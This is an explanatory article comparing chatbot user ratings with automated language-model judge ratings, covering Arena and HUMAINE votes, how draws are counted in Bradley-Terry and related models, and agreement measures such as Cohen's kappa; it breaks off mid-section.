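# User ratings and automated model ratings of chatbot answers: how they compare and what their disagreements show

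## How people and models rate chatbot answers

User ratings and automated model ratings are the two main ways to judge how well a chatbot answers. Users say how satisfied they were or vote for the better of two answers. In automated rating, a language model (the kind of program that also runs the chatbot) judges the answers, either by following written instructions or after training on earlier human judgments. Developers use both to choose which version of a model to release and to train the next one. Public leaderboards use them to rank competing models.

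Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a sum or a multiple-choice item, but a person or a model has to judge a travel post or advice on a quarrel with a landlord. How to interpret that judgment depends on who made it and who asked the question.

### Ratings inside a product

A *user rating* is any judgement of an answer or conversation by the person who used the chatbot. The most familiar forms are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and the request for a star rating when the conversation ends. The rater wrote the question, knows which product they are using, and usually rates one answer without seeing alternatives. They may also know what happened when they used the answer, such as whether a recipe worked.

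OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests new ChatGPT models on a small number of users before a full release. Staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users choose in side-by-side comparisons, and how people use the product. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI also used the thumbs ratings in training, as one of the signals that determine which answers the model learns to produce.

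Very few users rate chatbot answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 people's use of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) reports a larger but still small share for a consumer-goods firm, whose customers left a rating at the end of 537 of 8,880 support conversations (about 6%).

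The people who rate chatbot answers are not a random sample of users. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* used a language model to estimate satisfaction from every transcript, and the average estimate was 2.91 for customers who gave no rating and 3.62 for those who did. On the chat conversations, the model's estimates correlated at only about 0.65 with customers' actual ratings, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its exact size. For Anthropic's chatbot Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a thumbs-up share of 75.7% in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, but cautions that users choose whether to click the buttons, so these figures do not show what share of all users were content.

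### Anonymous votes on a public site

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Public comparison sites try to remove this influence by hiding the models' names. The best known is Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena.

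In Arena's Battle Mode, visitors write their own prompt and Arena picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side under neutral labels. A visitor who cannot decide between them may send a follow-up message to the same two models. The visitor then casts a *side-by-side vote*, a choice between two answers to the same prompt. In the 2023 and 2024 votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), visitors could pick either answer as the winner (a *decisive vote*) or choose "tie" or "both are bad" (a *draw*). Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, it then brings in new models for the next message.

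The site has two other modes. In one, visitors choose which models to compare and can see their names. In the other, they talk to a single model and do not vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the public ranking.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own account of the site, explains that it asks people to compare answers rather than score them because a crowd of strangers will not share one grading scale. The voters are hard to describe because anyone can vote, and the public log of votes from 2023 and 2024 identifies each voter only by a scrambled form of their network address, with no record of age, occupation or reason for visiting. The early votes were also based on short conversations. The first 243,329, from about 90,000 users, averaged 1.3 turns.

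Arena has grown much larger since then. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month for the whole platform, which also compares images, video and code. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, a much higher rate than for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though the total includes conversations in the mode without voting.

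Arena earns money by selling evaluations to companies, including the makers of the models it ranks. It also tests some of those makers' unreleased models under codenames. According to the same announcement, its annualized revenue was $100 million.

### Recruited raters and the HUMAINE study

The third human source is the *panel rating*, which comes from a person whom researchers recruit, and usually pay, to rate an answer or conversation meant for somebody else. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) is a typical example. Its 428 raters were all in the United States, had a degree and a long record of similar tasks, and earned $16 an hour. Each compared two interfaces that different methods had produced for a query the rater had not written, then picked a winner or a tie on seven qualities and overall. Three people judged each item, and the majority verdict stood. Paying raters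 largely solves the problem of missing ratings, since nearly everyone who takes the job completes it. But the raters have to guess what the person who wrote the query wanted.

HUMAINE, the largest recruited study of this sort to publish regular results in 2026, avoids the guessing by having participants hold the conversation themselves. Prolific, which runs the study, is in the business of supplying research participants. Sacra's *Prolific Builds Human Evaluation Platform*, an investor-research note, lists leading AI laboratories among Prolific's customers and treats HUMAINE as an extension of that business. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings reveal things automated tests miss.

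Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, set out the design. A participant chooses a topic and types into a single box, which sends each message to two anonymised models at once. Both replies appear word by word, so differences in speed are visible along with differences in content. After at least three turns (the median was six) the ballot opens. It asks for model A, model B or a tie on four dimensions:

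- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- interaction fluidity, meaning how smoothly the model follows the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety

A fifth question asks for the overall winner. Another language model flags one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and the study removes participants after three warnings. The researchers recruited people in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and political affiliation so that they could weight the results to census figures. By June 2026, the study covered 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 decisive votes, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*.

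HUMAINE votes are user ratings, since these people judge answers to their own messages. But the participants are recruited and paid, and someone who has to find a topic for a 15-minute task may need the answer less than someone who came looking for help.

### Automated judges

The first automatic scores for machine-written text, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarisation, counted how many words and short phrases an output shared with a reference text written by a person. This works reasonably well when good outputs resemble one another. It is less suited to open-ended requests, where two excellent replies may have hardly a phrase in common and a bad one can contain all the right vocabulary. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered such scores ineffective for open-ended chatbot questions and used a strong language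 model to judge the answers instead.

An *automated judge* is a language model used to rate chatbot answers. Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways of using such a judge, and theirs is still the usual division.

In *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs of models grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the 427 on Arena's text board make 90,951.

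In *single-answer grading* the judge gives each answer its own score, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of answers. However, scores are less stable than comparisons when the judge model changes, and they can miss small differences between two good answers. The scale and instructions vary between studies. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) had models rate whole conversations from 0 to 10, in some versions after writing a summary. One prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has the judge rate the user's likely satisfaction from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the reply clearly fails the user's need and 4 that it has only minor shortcomings. The judge must use only the task, the conversation so far and the reply, and no profile of the user.

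*Reference-guided grading* adds a correct solution to the judge model's prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials. They then introduced this method, and GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 3 of 20. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but the method is still useful wherever a trusted solution exists.

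A *reward model* is an automated judge that outputs only a number. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that produces a single value. They then train it on human choices between pairs of answers, so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher value. Reward models and other signals rate a chatbot's answers during its training, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely. *BoRP* (2026) describes a related method for measuring satisfaction, which derives a score from a language model's internal activity as it processes a conversation and needed only 700 expert annotations for training.

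Much of the appeal of automated rating is its low cost. *BoRP* costs about $4 to run per 100,000 conversations. A HUMAINE participant earns £2.25 for one ballot, which takes roughly 15 minutes at £9 an hour.

### One prompt, a vote and a judge call

An example from Zheng and colleagues illustrates the difference between the raters. A user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects their daily life. The model LLaMA-13B gave three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna-13B gave a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

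A visitor to Arena who typed those questions would see both answers without the models' names and would almost certainly vote for the second. They would also know why they asked. Someone with a mortgage to renew might care only about the paragraph on interest rates, while someone studying for an exam might want a shorter answer. But they would have no answer key, and they probably wouldn't know the correct answers themselves.

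For the automated verdict, a program sent GPT-4 the conversation with the two sets of replies labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. GPT-4 returned a few paragraphs of explanation, describing the first reply as repetitive and the second as more helpful, "relevant and accurate". In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues made a second call with the order reversed to guard against a preference for whichever answer comes first. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

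It was reasonable to prefer the second answer but wrong to praise its accuracy. Vicuna had written that when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. In standard economics the opposite happens, because buying bonds raises their price and so lowers interest rates. A visitor who didn't know this could easily have missed the error too. A reference answer in the prompt might have exposed it.

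The judge had no information about why the visitor asked or what they did afterwards. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters. It tried to predict how satisfied users would say they were with AI overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. A method that used both the summary and users' behaviour predicted this better than methods that rated the summary alone. Panel raters are in much the same position as the judge, because they also have the text without knowing what the user needed.

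### From votes to a score

A pile of votes on pairs does not yet rank anything, particularly when most models have never met most others. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that gives each chatbot one strength score, *s*, and ties the scores to the chance of winning a vote:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and the higher-scoring model's chance rises towards 100% as the gap widens. These chances depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Two models can be compared without direct votes between them, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues gave votes on the frequent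 pairs less weight.

Arena reports its scores on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. That 7-point gap is a difference of 0.04 in *s*. If we ignore Arena's adjustment for writing style, Carbon would win about 51% of decisive votes against Argon and about 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, which had 1,305 points.

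The same formula is commonly used to train reward models, with a score for each answer instead of each chatbot. Petrova and colleagues extended it for HUMAINE to adjust for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. They also added a separate term for ties, because the basic formula allows only a win for A or a win for B.

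## What a draw means and how it is counted

Users picked no winner in more than a third of the Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues count 18.7% of all votes as ties and another 17.0% as "both are bad". Anyone who turns votes into a ranking has to decide how to count these, and that decision can move two models closer together or further apart even though the votes stay the same.

People call a draw for several reasons. Both answers may be good, or both may be useless. The prompt may be so easy that hardly any model could fail it. Two chatbots asked for the capital of France will both answer Paris, which doesn't show which is stronger. Some voters are unsure, for example because they suspect a factual error they can't check, and may reasonably refuse to choose. Others skim two long answers and click the neutral button because they want to get on with the conversation. Their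 votes look the same in the data as those of people who compared the answers line by line.

### Ballots with two, three and four options

A two-option ballot has no draw, so voters who see no difference must still pick A or B. If they pick at random, their votes split about evenly and pull the win rate towards 50%. But they may instead tend to pick the longer answer or the one on the left, and their votes will then look like a real preference.

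HUMAINE's ballot adds a third option, "tie", so people don't have to pick a winner, but a tie can mean that both answers were excellent or that both were terrible. Arena's four options separate these cases, as do those of SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that Scale AI runs inside its own chat application. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists the choices as left preferred, right preferred, "both good" and "both bad". The "both bad" option helps show whether the models are good enough, not only which is better. Chen and colleagues treat a "both are bad" vote as a sign that neither answer reached the voter's own threshold. The share of such votes rose, and after accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, they attribute the rest of the rise to voters becoming more demanding.

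Some rating systems also let people skip a comparison. Showdown users can do this before they see either answer, which suits people who don't want to compare answers. Because they haven't seen the answers, they are no more likely to skip hard comparisons than easy ones. An evaluation tool from NVIDIA gives annotators five levels of preference, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", as well as "both bad" and "skip". Its skip button is beside the answers, so a skip may also mean that the pair was hard to judge.

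A vote can also affect the rest of the conversation. LMArena (2025) explains that the winning answer becomes part of the context for the next two models, while after a draw each new model gets the earlier answer from its own side. Showdown continues from the winner or, after a draw, from the model the user was already talking to. A user who wants to keep one answer in the conversation therefore has a reason to vote for it, even if they think the other is just as good.

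Most rankings ignore whether a draw means that both answers were good or both were bad. Showdown scores both kinds as 0.5. *CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that operate computers, keeps "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it describes quality, but counts it as a tie in the ratings because it expresses no preference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoding of public Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 but a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. Treating all draws alike makes sense for finding out which model beats its rivals, while scoring "both are bad" as a loss comes closer to measuring whether users got an acceptable answer.

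### Dropping, splitting and modelling draws

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. Forty vote for A, 25 vote for B and 35 call a draw.

The simplest method is to drop the draws. A then has 40 of the 65 decisive votes, or 61.5%. Its odds of winning are 40 to 25, or 1.6, which gives it a lead of about 82 points on Elo, the chess rating scale that Arena uses.

A more common method gives each model half a win for every draw. A then has 57.5 points out of 100, and its rating lead shrinks to about 53. Chatbot Arena adopted an equivalent rule in 2023, counting each draw as both a win and a loss. *CoArena* also splits draws. It describes this as the standard approximation and says a separate draw parameter is appropriate when there are enough draws to estimate it. LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank, the software behind its current leaderboards, describes a Bradley-Terry model with an extension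 for features such as writing style, but doesn't mention a draw parameter.

Both methods have drawbacks. With half-wins, A's lead depends on how many uninformative prompts people happen to send. If voters added 100 very easy prompts and called a draw on every one, the lead would fall from 53 points to about 26, even though nobody had changed their mind about the prompts where the models differed. Dropping draws hides how often the models tie. A result of 40 to 25 gives an 82-point lead whether there were 35 draws or 935, but with 935 draws most users would never notice a difference between the models.

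The remaining option is to give draws their own probability. Two formulas from around 1970 are still the usual choices. Both use strengths π = e<sup>s</sup>, where *s* is the Bradley-Terry score.

Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge perceives some difference between two options and names a winner only when that difference passes a threshold. A parameter θ, which is at least 1, sets the threshold:

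$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \theta\pi_B} \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_B + \theta\pi_A}$$

$$P(\text{draw}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,\pi_A\pi_B}{(\pi_A + \theta\pi_B)(\pi_B + \theta\pi_A)}$$

When θ is 1, draws never happen and the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In the example, θ is about 2.12 and the strength ratio is about 1.41, which corresponds to a 60-point lead.

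Davidson (1970) began from a different principle. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, it is Luce's choice axiom, which here requires A's chance of winning divided by B's to equal the ratio of their strengths. Rao and Kupper's formula does not satisfy it. Davidson made the chance of a draw proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, with a parameter ν for how readily people call draws:

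$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}} \qquad P(\text{draw}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

In the example the strength ratio is 40/25 = 1.6, and ν is 35/√(40 × 25), or about 1.11.

| Method | What it gives for the 100 votes | A's lead (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | A has 57.5% of the points | 53 |
| Rao-Kupper | strength ratio 1.41, θ = 2.12 | 60 |
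| Draws dropped | A has 61.5% of decisive votes | 82 |
| Davidson | strength ratio 1.6, ν = 1.11 | 82 |

Davidson's formula can be split into two steps, first whether there is a winner and then who it is. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that the threshold in Rao and Kupper's formula affects both steps. The two formulas therefore give different leads for the same votes.

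With only two models, Davidson's formula gives the same lead as dropping the draws. In a larger ranking, where a single ν covers every pair, the lead differs because a draw counts as some evidence that two models are close. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that if all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's formula ranks competitors in the same order as a table with two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. Counting a draw as half a win for each model would give the same order, though the distances between models can differ.

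HUMAINE combines the two approaches. Petrova and colleagues fit Davidson's formula with a separate ν for each of the five questions on the ballot. They then report each model's expected total points from one match against each of the other models, counting a draw as half a point. For the 100 votes above, this would again give 57.5%, but as a forecast of results rather than the basis for estimating strength.

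A draw does not show which answer is better, however it is counted. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, counted draws as half-wins when ranking other kinds of language software, and found that rankings need more comparisons to settle when draws are frequent.

### Whether draws show equal ability

Counting a draw as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are equally strong. A model rated 200 points above its opponent is expected to score about 76%, so a draw, which counts as 50%, lowers its rating and raises its opponent's. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspecting that draws depend more on the prompt than on the models.

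The researchers used three sets of public Arena votes: 106,000 on text answers, 24,000 on chatbots with web search and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. For each of four rating systems, the researchers went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They then repeated the exercise without updating the ratings after draws, but still included draws among the results to be predicted.

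Ignoring the draws improved the predictions. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a Bradley-Terry version that updates after every vote, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from having less data.

These gains are small. For Elo on the search votes, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Still, if draws were good evidence of equal strength, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse. But the experiment tests only one use of draws, in systems that pull two ratings together after each draw. Tang and colleagues did not try Davidson's or Rao and Kupper's formula, and TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in margin for draws, gained the least. I therefore take the result as evidence more against counting draws as half-wins than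 against draws being informative.

 

In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity (highly objective ones). This fits the idea that models tend to give the same correct answer to easy factual questions. The effect is moderate. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, 48% of votes on the very easy prompts would be draws.

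The labels are a weak point because a language model, GPT-4.1, assigned them, and Tang and colleagues report no check against human ratings. A prompt that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy may not have seemed easy to the person who wrote it. The voter may also have cared little about the prompt, such as a bare "hi", so indifference could explain the draw as well as easiness does. The analysis also has only one category of draw, so it cannot show whether the extra draws on easy prompts were mostly "both good" votes, as the explanation requires.

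The researchers also found almost no connection between how closely two models are rated and how often they draw. Only in the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps were draws less likely, by 4% to 11%. Davidson's formula also predicts a weak connection. With ν at 1.11, equal models draw 36% of the time, and models 200 points apart draw 32% of the time. The nearly flat pattern is therefore not strong evidence that draws have little to do with equal ability, and draws could still carry some information about strength.

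A rating averages over thousands of prompts, so two models may be far apart overall and still both answer an easy question perfectly. A voter who calls that a draw is right about the answers. Tang and colleagues' results support the conclusion that a single draw is poor evidence that two models are equal, even when the two answers were equally good.

### The same conversation, different draw rates

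HUMAINE shows how much draws depend on the question. Participants judging the same models in the same conversations called a draw in 10% of cases when asked for the overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65% draw rate. The models may have become equally safe, or safety may be hard to judge in this kind of conversation. They lean towards the second, because participants chose their own topics and mostly asked for information, which gives a model few chances to behave badly. They recommend testing qualities like safety in scenarios designed to bring them out. If the second explanation is right, most of these draws mean that the participant saw too little to judge, and they should not be reported as evidence that the models are equally trustworthy.

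Draw rates also vary with age. The draw rate for the overall winner rises from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. For task performance and reasoning, it rises from 32% to 39%. For communication style, it stays between 17% and 20% in every age group.

HUMAINE's 10% draw rate for the overall winner is far below Arena's rate of more than a third. Similarity between models does not obviously explain Arena's higher rate, since HUMAINE favours pairings whose outcome is hard to predict. HUMAINE participants are paid, exchange at least three messages with the models, have no "both bad" button, and can record their doubts on four narrower questions. Any of these differences could lower the draw rate, but the study did not vary them separately.

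### A judge and a fact count on Search Arena

Automated judges can call draws much less often than users do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) studied 5,103 single-question battles from Search Arena, the part of Arena for chatbots with web search. Users called 20.5% of them ties and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%. When GPT-4.1 compared the same answers, it called a draw in only 4.25% of the battles.

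The instructions probably explain some of this. They told GPT-4.1 to call a draw if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. They did not cover cases where both answers were bad or where GPT-4.1 was unsure.

The researchers compared this judge with a method that scores each answer by the facts it contains, which they call nuggets. A search program goes through the web pages that the two chatbots found and picks out the passages most relevant to the user's question. GPT-4.1 reads these passages and both answers, then lists the facts a good answer should contain, about 12 or 13 per battle. It then marks each fact as supported, partly supported or missing in each answer. The answer with the higher score wins, unless the scores are within 0.07 of each other, which counts as a draw.

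GPT-4.1 as a direct judge picked the user's winner in 2,298 battles, against 1,862 for the fact-scoring method, but it also reversed the user's choice more often, 1,102 times against 817. Draws explain much of both differences. Where the user had named a winner, the fact-scoring method called a draw in roughly 800 battles and the direct judge in only about 75. In battles where the user and the method both named a winner, the direct judge matched the user 68% of the time and the fact-scoring method 70%. The fact-scoring method therefore made fewer reversals mainly because it called more draws, and only slightly because it matched the user more often when it named a winner.

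How often the method called a draw depended on the threshold. The researchers tried values from 0.05 to 0.15 and kept the one that split the method's verdicts most evenly between A, B and a draw in battles users had called ties. The method therefore agreed with only about a third of users' ties. They chose the threshold using the same battles on which they evaluated the method. When they left out the web pages, GPT-4.1 listed fewer facts, the scores became coarser, and they raised the threshold to 0.1.

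Reversals by the fact-scoring method were somewhat more common for open-ended questions:

| Type of question | Battles | User's choice reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 196 | 19% |
| Based on an assumption | 28 | 18% |
| Many-sided | 299 | 18% |
| Incomplete | 631 | 16% |
| Subjective | 601 | 15% |
| Needing knowledge | 1,142 | 15% |
| Needing reasoning | 288 | 14% |
| Harmful | 92 | 9% |

One user typed only "Potatoes". The first answer covered history and nutrition, and the second covered varieties and cooking. The user preferred the second, but the first did better on the fact count. Cases like this make the pattern plausible, but the differences are small. The 19% for the 196 ambiguous questions has a margin of error of five to six points either way. Rates varied about as much between languages, from 13% for French to 20% for German. German users declared the fewest ties, which left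 more battles in which a reversal was possible.

### Draws that depend on the scoring scale

When a judge scores each answer separately, the number of draws depends largely on the scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge using a coarse scale of about 20 values gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When asked to compare two answers directly, it called a draw in 3.9%. For 3,662 pairs that had tied on score although the reference standard preferred one answer, the judge named a winner 97.9% of the time in direct comparison and was right in 78.5% of those pairs. In most of these ties, then, the judge could detect a difference that its scores had not shown.

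Finer scales have the opposite problem. Two scores are almost never exactly equal, so researchers have to decide how small a gap counts as a draw. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, offers some evidence for a cut-off. The judge's preference matched the human choice 87.0% of the time when its scores were more than ten points apart, but only 46.7% of the time, no better than chance, when they were less than two points apart. Treating gaps under two points as draws therefore loses little information. But the same cut-off can produce very different draw rates with different judges. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), people called draws about 40% of the time, while judges' draw rates under a single rule ranged from 13% to 47%.

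### Draws made by swapping the answers

Many researchers, including Zheng and colleagues, show the judge each pair of answers in both orders to guard against position bias. If the verdict changes, they record a draw, even if the judge picked a winner both times.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) applied this rule to five recent judges on 4,000 Arena battles. The share of draws ranged from 11.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 22.1% for GPT-6 Luna. Nearly all of these draws were recorded because the judge changed its verdict. Opus gave consistent verdicts in 89.4% of battles and changed its verdict in the other 10.6%, which leaves only about 1% in which it called a draw both times. That share was even lower for the other four judges.

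Some judges give different results when shown the same input again, so not every change is due to position. Han and Kim ran 500 of the battles three times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same result all three times in every battle, so random variation is unlikely to explain its changes. Luna did so in only 80.7% of battles, which suggests that some of its draws were due to chance.

A changed verdict is informative because a judge tends to change its verdict when it has only a weak preference. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that judges changed their verdicts in 24% to 45% of comparisons between search results. When they kept their verdicts, they were right at least 85% of the time. One judge, Gemma, was right in about 50% of all comparisons, wrong in 6%, and changed its verdict in the remaining 44%.

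Such a draw differs from a user's. A user who clicks "tie" has declined to choose between the answers, whereas the judge has usually picked a different answer in each order. Nor can a judge's draw stand for "both are bad", because if one of two useless answers is slightly less useless, a consistent judge will name it the winner. Han and Kim had excluded every battle that users called a draw, so all of their judges' draws fell where a user had picked a winner, and each one lowers the measured agreement between judge and user. The users voted only once, with the answers in one order, so nobody knows how many of their decisive votes would have changed if the answers had been swapped.

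## How agreement is measured on single answers

The same 100 pairs of verdicts can give an agreement rate of 54% or 76%, depending on how draws are handled. Published studies of automated judges differ in this choice and in several less visible ones, so a percentage alone is weak evidence of how well a judge predicts what users think.

### One table, four agreement rates

The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose 100 users each vote on one battle, and an automated judge then compares the same pairs of answers:

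| | Judge: A | Judge: draw | Judge: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: A | 26 | 1 | 8 | 35 |
| User: draw | 14 | 2 | 14 | 30 |
| User: B | 8 | 1 | 26 | 35 |
| Total | 48 | 4 | 48 | 100 |

These numbers are invented, but the gap in draws is about as wide as the one between users and GPT-4.1 on Search Arena.

The user and the judge match in the cells on the diagonal, which add up to 54, so the agreement rate is 54%. If we drop every battle that either of them called a draw, they match in 52 of the remaining 68, or 76%. If we drop only the battles that users called draws, they match in 52 of 70, or 74%. If we keep all the battles and count everything except opposite winners as agreement, the rate is 84%.

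Most of the mismatches involve draws. In 28 of the 46, the user called a draw and the judge named a winner. In 16, the two named opposite winners. Because the judge called four draws and users called 30, agreement could not exceed 74%, however well the judge compared the answers. The plain agreement rate counts both kinds of mismatch equally, although a user who saw no difference has less reason to object to the judge's choice than one who preferred the other answer.

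The rate also depends on which answers are compared. When Zheng and colleagues grouped decisive votes by pair of models, GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% on the most lopsided pairs. A test set full of lopsided pairs therefore raises the agreement rate for almost any judge. Choosing comparisons that are easy to annotate can have a similar effect. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% agreement between people and judges on coding answers, but the researchers had picked comparisons of this kind.

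### Correcting for luck

Two raters can agree often without reading the answers. If each calls a draw 80% of the time and otherwise picks A or B at random, they will agree on 66% of battles (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, therefore uses chance-corrected agreement to compare judges with one another.

The most common such measure is *Cohen's kappa*:

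$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement rate, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate we would expect if both raters gave each verdict as often as they do now but voted independently. In the table, users choose A 35% of the time and the judge 48%, so they would both choose A by chance in 16.8% of battles. They would also both choose B in 16.8%, and draws add 1.2%, which makes 34.8% in all. Kappa is then (0.54 − 0.348) / (1 − 0.348), or about 0.29, which means the observed agreement is 29% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

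| Treatment of draws | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 battles | 54% | 0.29 |
| Users' draws removed | 74% | 0.50 |
| Every draw removed | 76% | 0.53 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical. If cases where one rater calls a draw and the other picks a winner count as half an agreement, kappa for all 100 battles rises to 0.37.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most answers, if one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for rule-breaking. Both pass the same 90, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the answers, but two raters who each passed 95% at random would be expected to agree on 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, as *AdversaBench* (2026) explains. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*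 (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports the raw agreement rate with two alternatives less sensitive to the imbalance. One of them, PABAK, is twice the agreement rate minus one when there are two possible verdicts, which gives 0.80 in the example above.

Both numbers are correct. The two raters agree on nearly every answer, but they never both marked the same answer as a failure. For anyone using the ratings to catch failures, that matters more than the overall agreement.

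### When raters give scores

Stars and 0–100 scores need other measures, because two raters seldom choose exactly the same number. *Pearson correlation* shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. *Spearman correlation* does the same with the rank order of the scores. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the judge's score *J* and the human score *H*:

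$$r = \frac{\sum (J_i - \bar{J})(H_i - \bar{H})}{\sqrt{\sum (J_i - \bar{J})^2 \sum (H_i - \bar{H})^2}} \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum |J_i - H_i|$$

Suppose people give four answers 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, and one judge gives them 40, 60, 80 and 100. The judge's correlation with people is a perfect 1, although each of its scores is 20 points too high. Another judge gives every answer 50. Its mean absolute error is also 20, but it scores the best and worst answers the same, and its correlation is undefined because its scores never vary. Many researchers also report the *signed bias*, the average of *J* − *H*, which shows whether a judge is generous or harsh. It is +20 for the first judge and 0 for the second, although the second judge's scores are useless for ranking answers.

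The generous judge is ideal for choosing the best of several answers, but the judge that always gives 50 would be better for estimating users' average satisfaction. Correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. A few very bad answers that everyone scores near zero can raise it a lot, even if the judge and the people disagree about all the others.

### Where "over 80% agreement" comes from

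The best-known agreement figure for automated judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers, and collected about 3,000 expert votes. They asked these voters to use the tie button sparingly. To include ordinary users, they also drew about 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena, cast from 2,114 IP addresses. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted a change of verdict as a tie.

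They calculated agreement once with draws included and once on only the decisive votes, where both raters named a winner. The expert figures below are for the first part of each question, with the number of compared votes in brackets.

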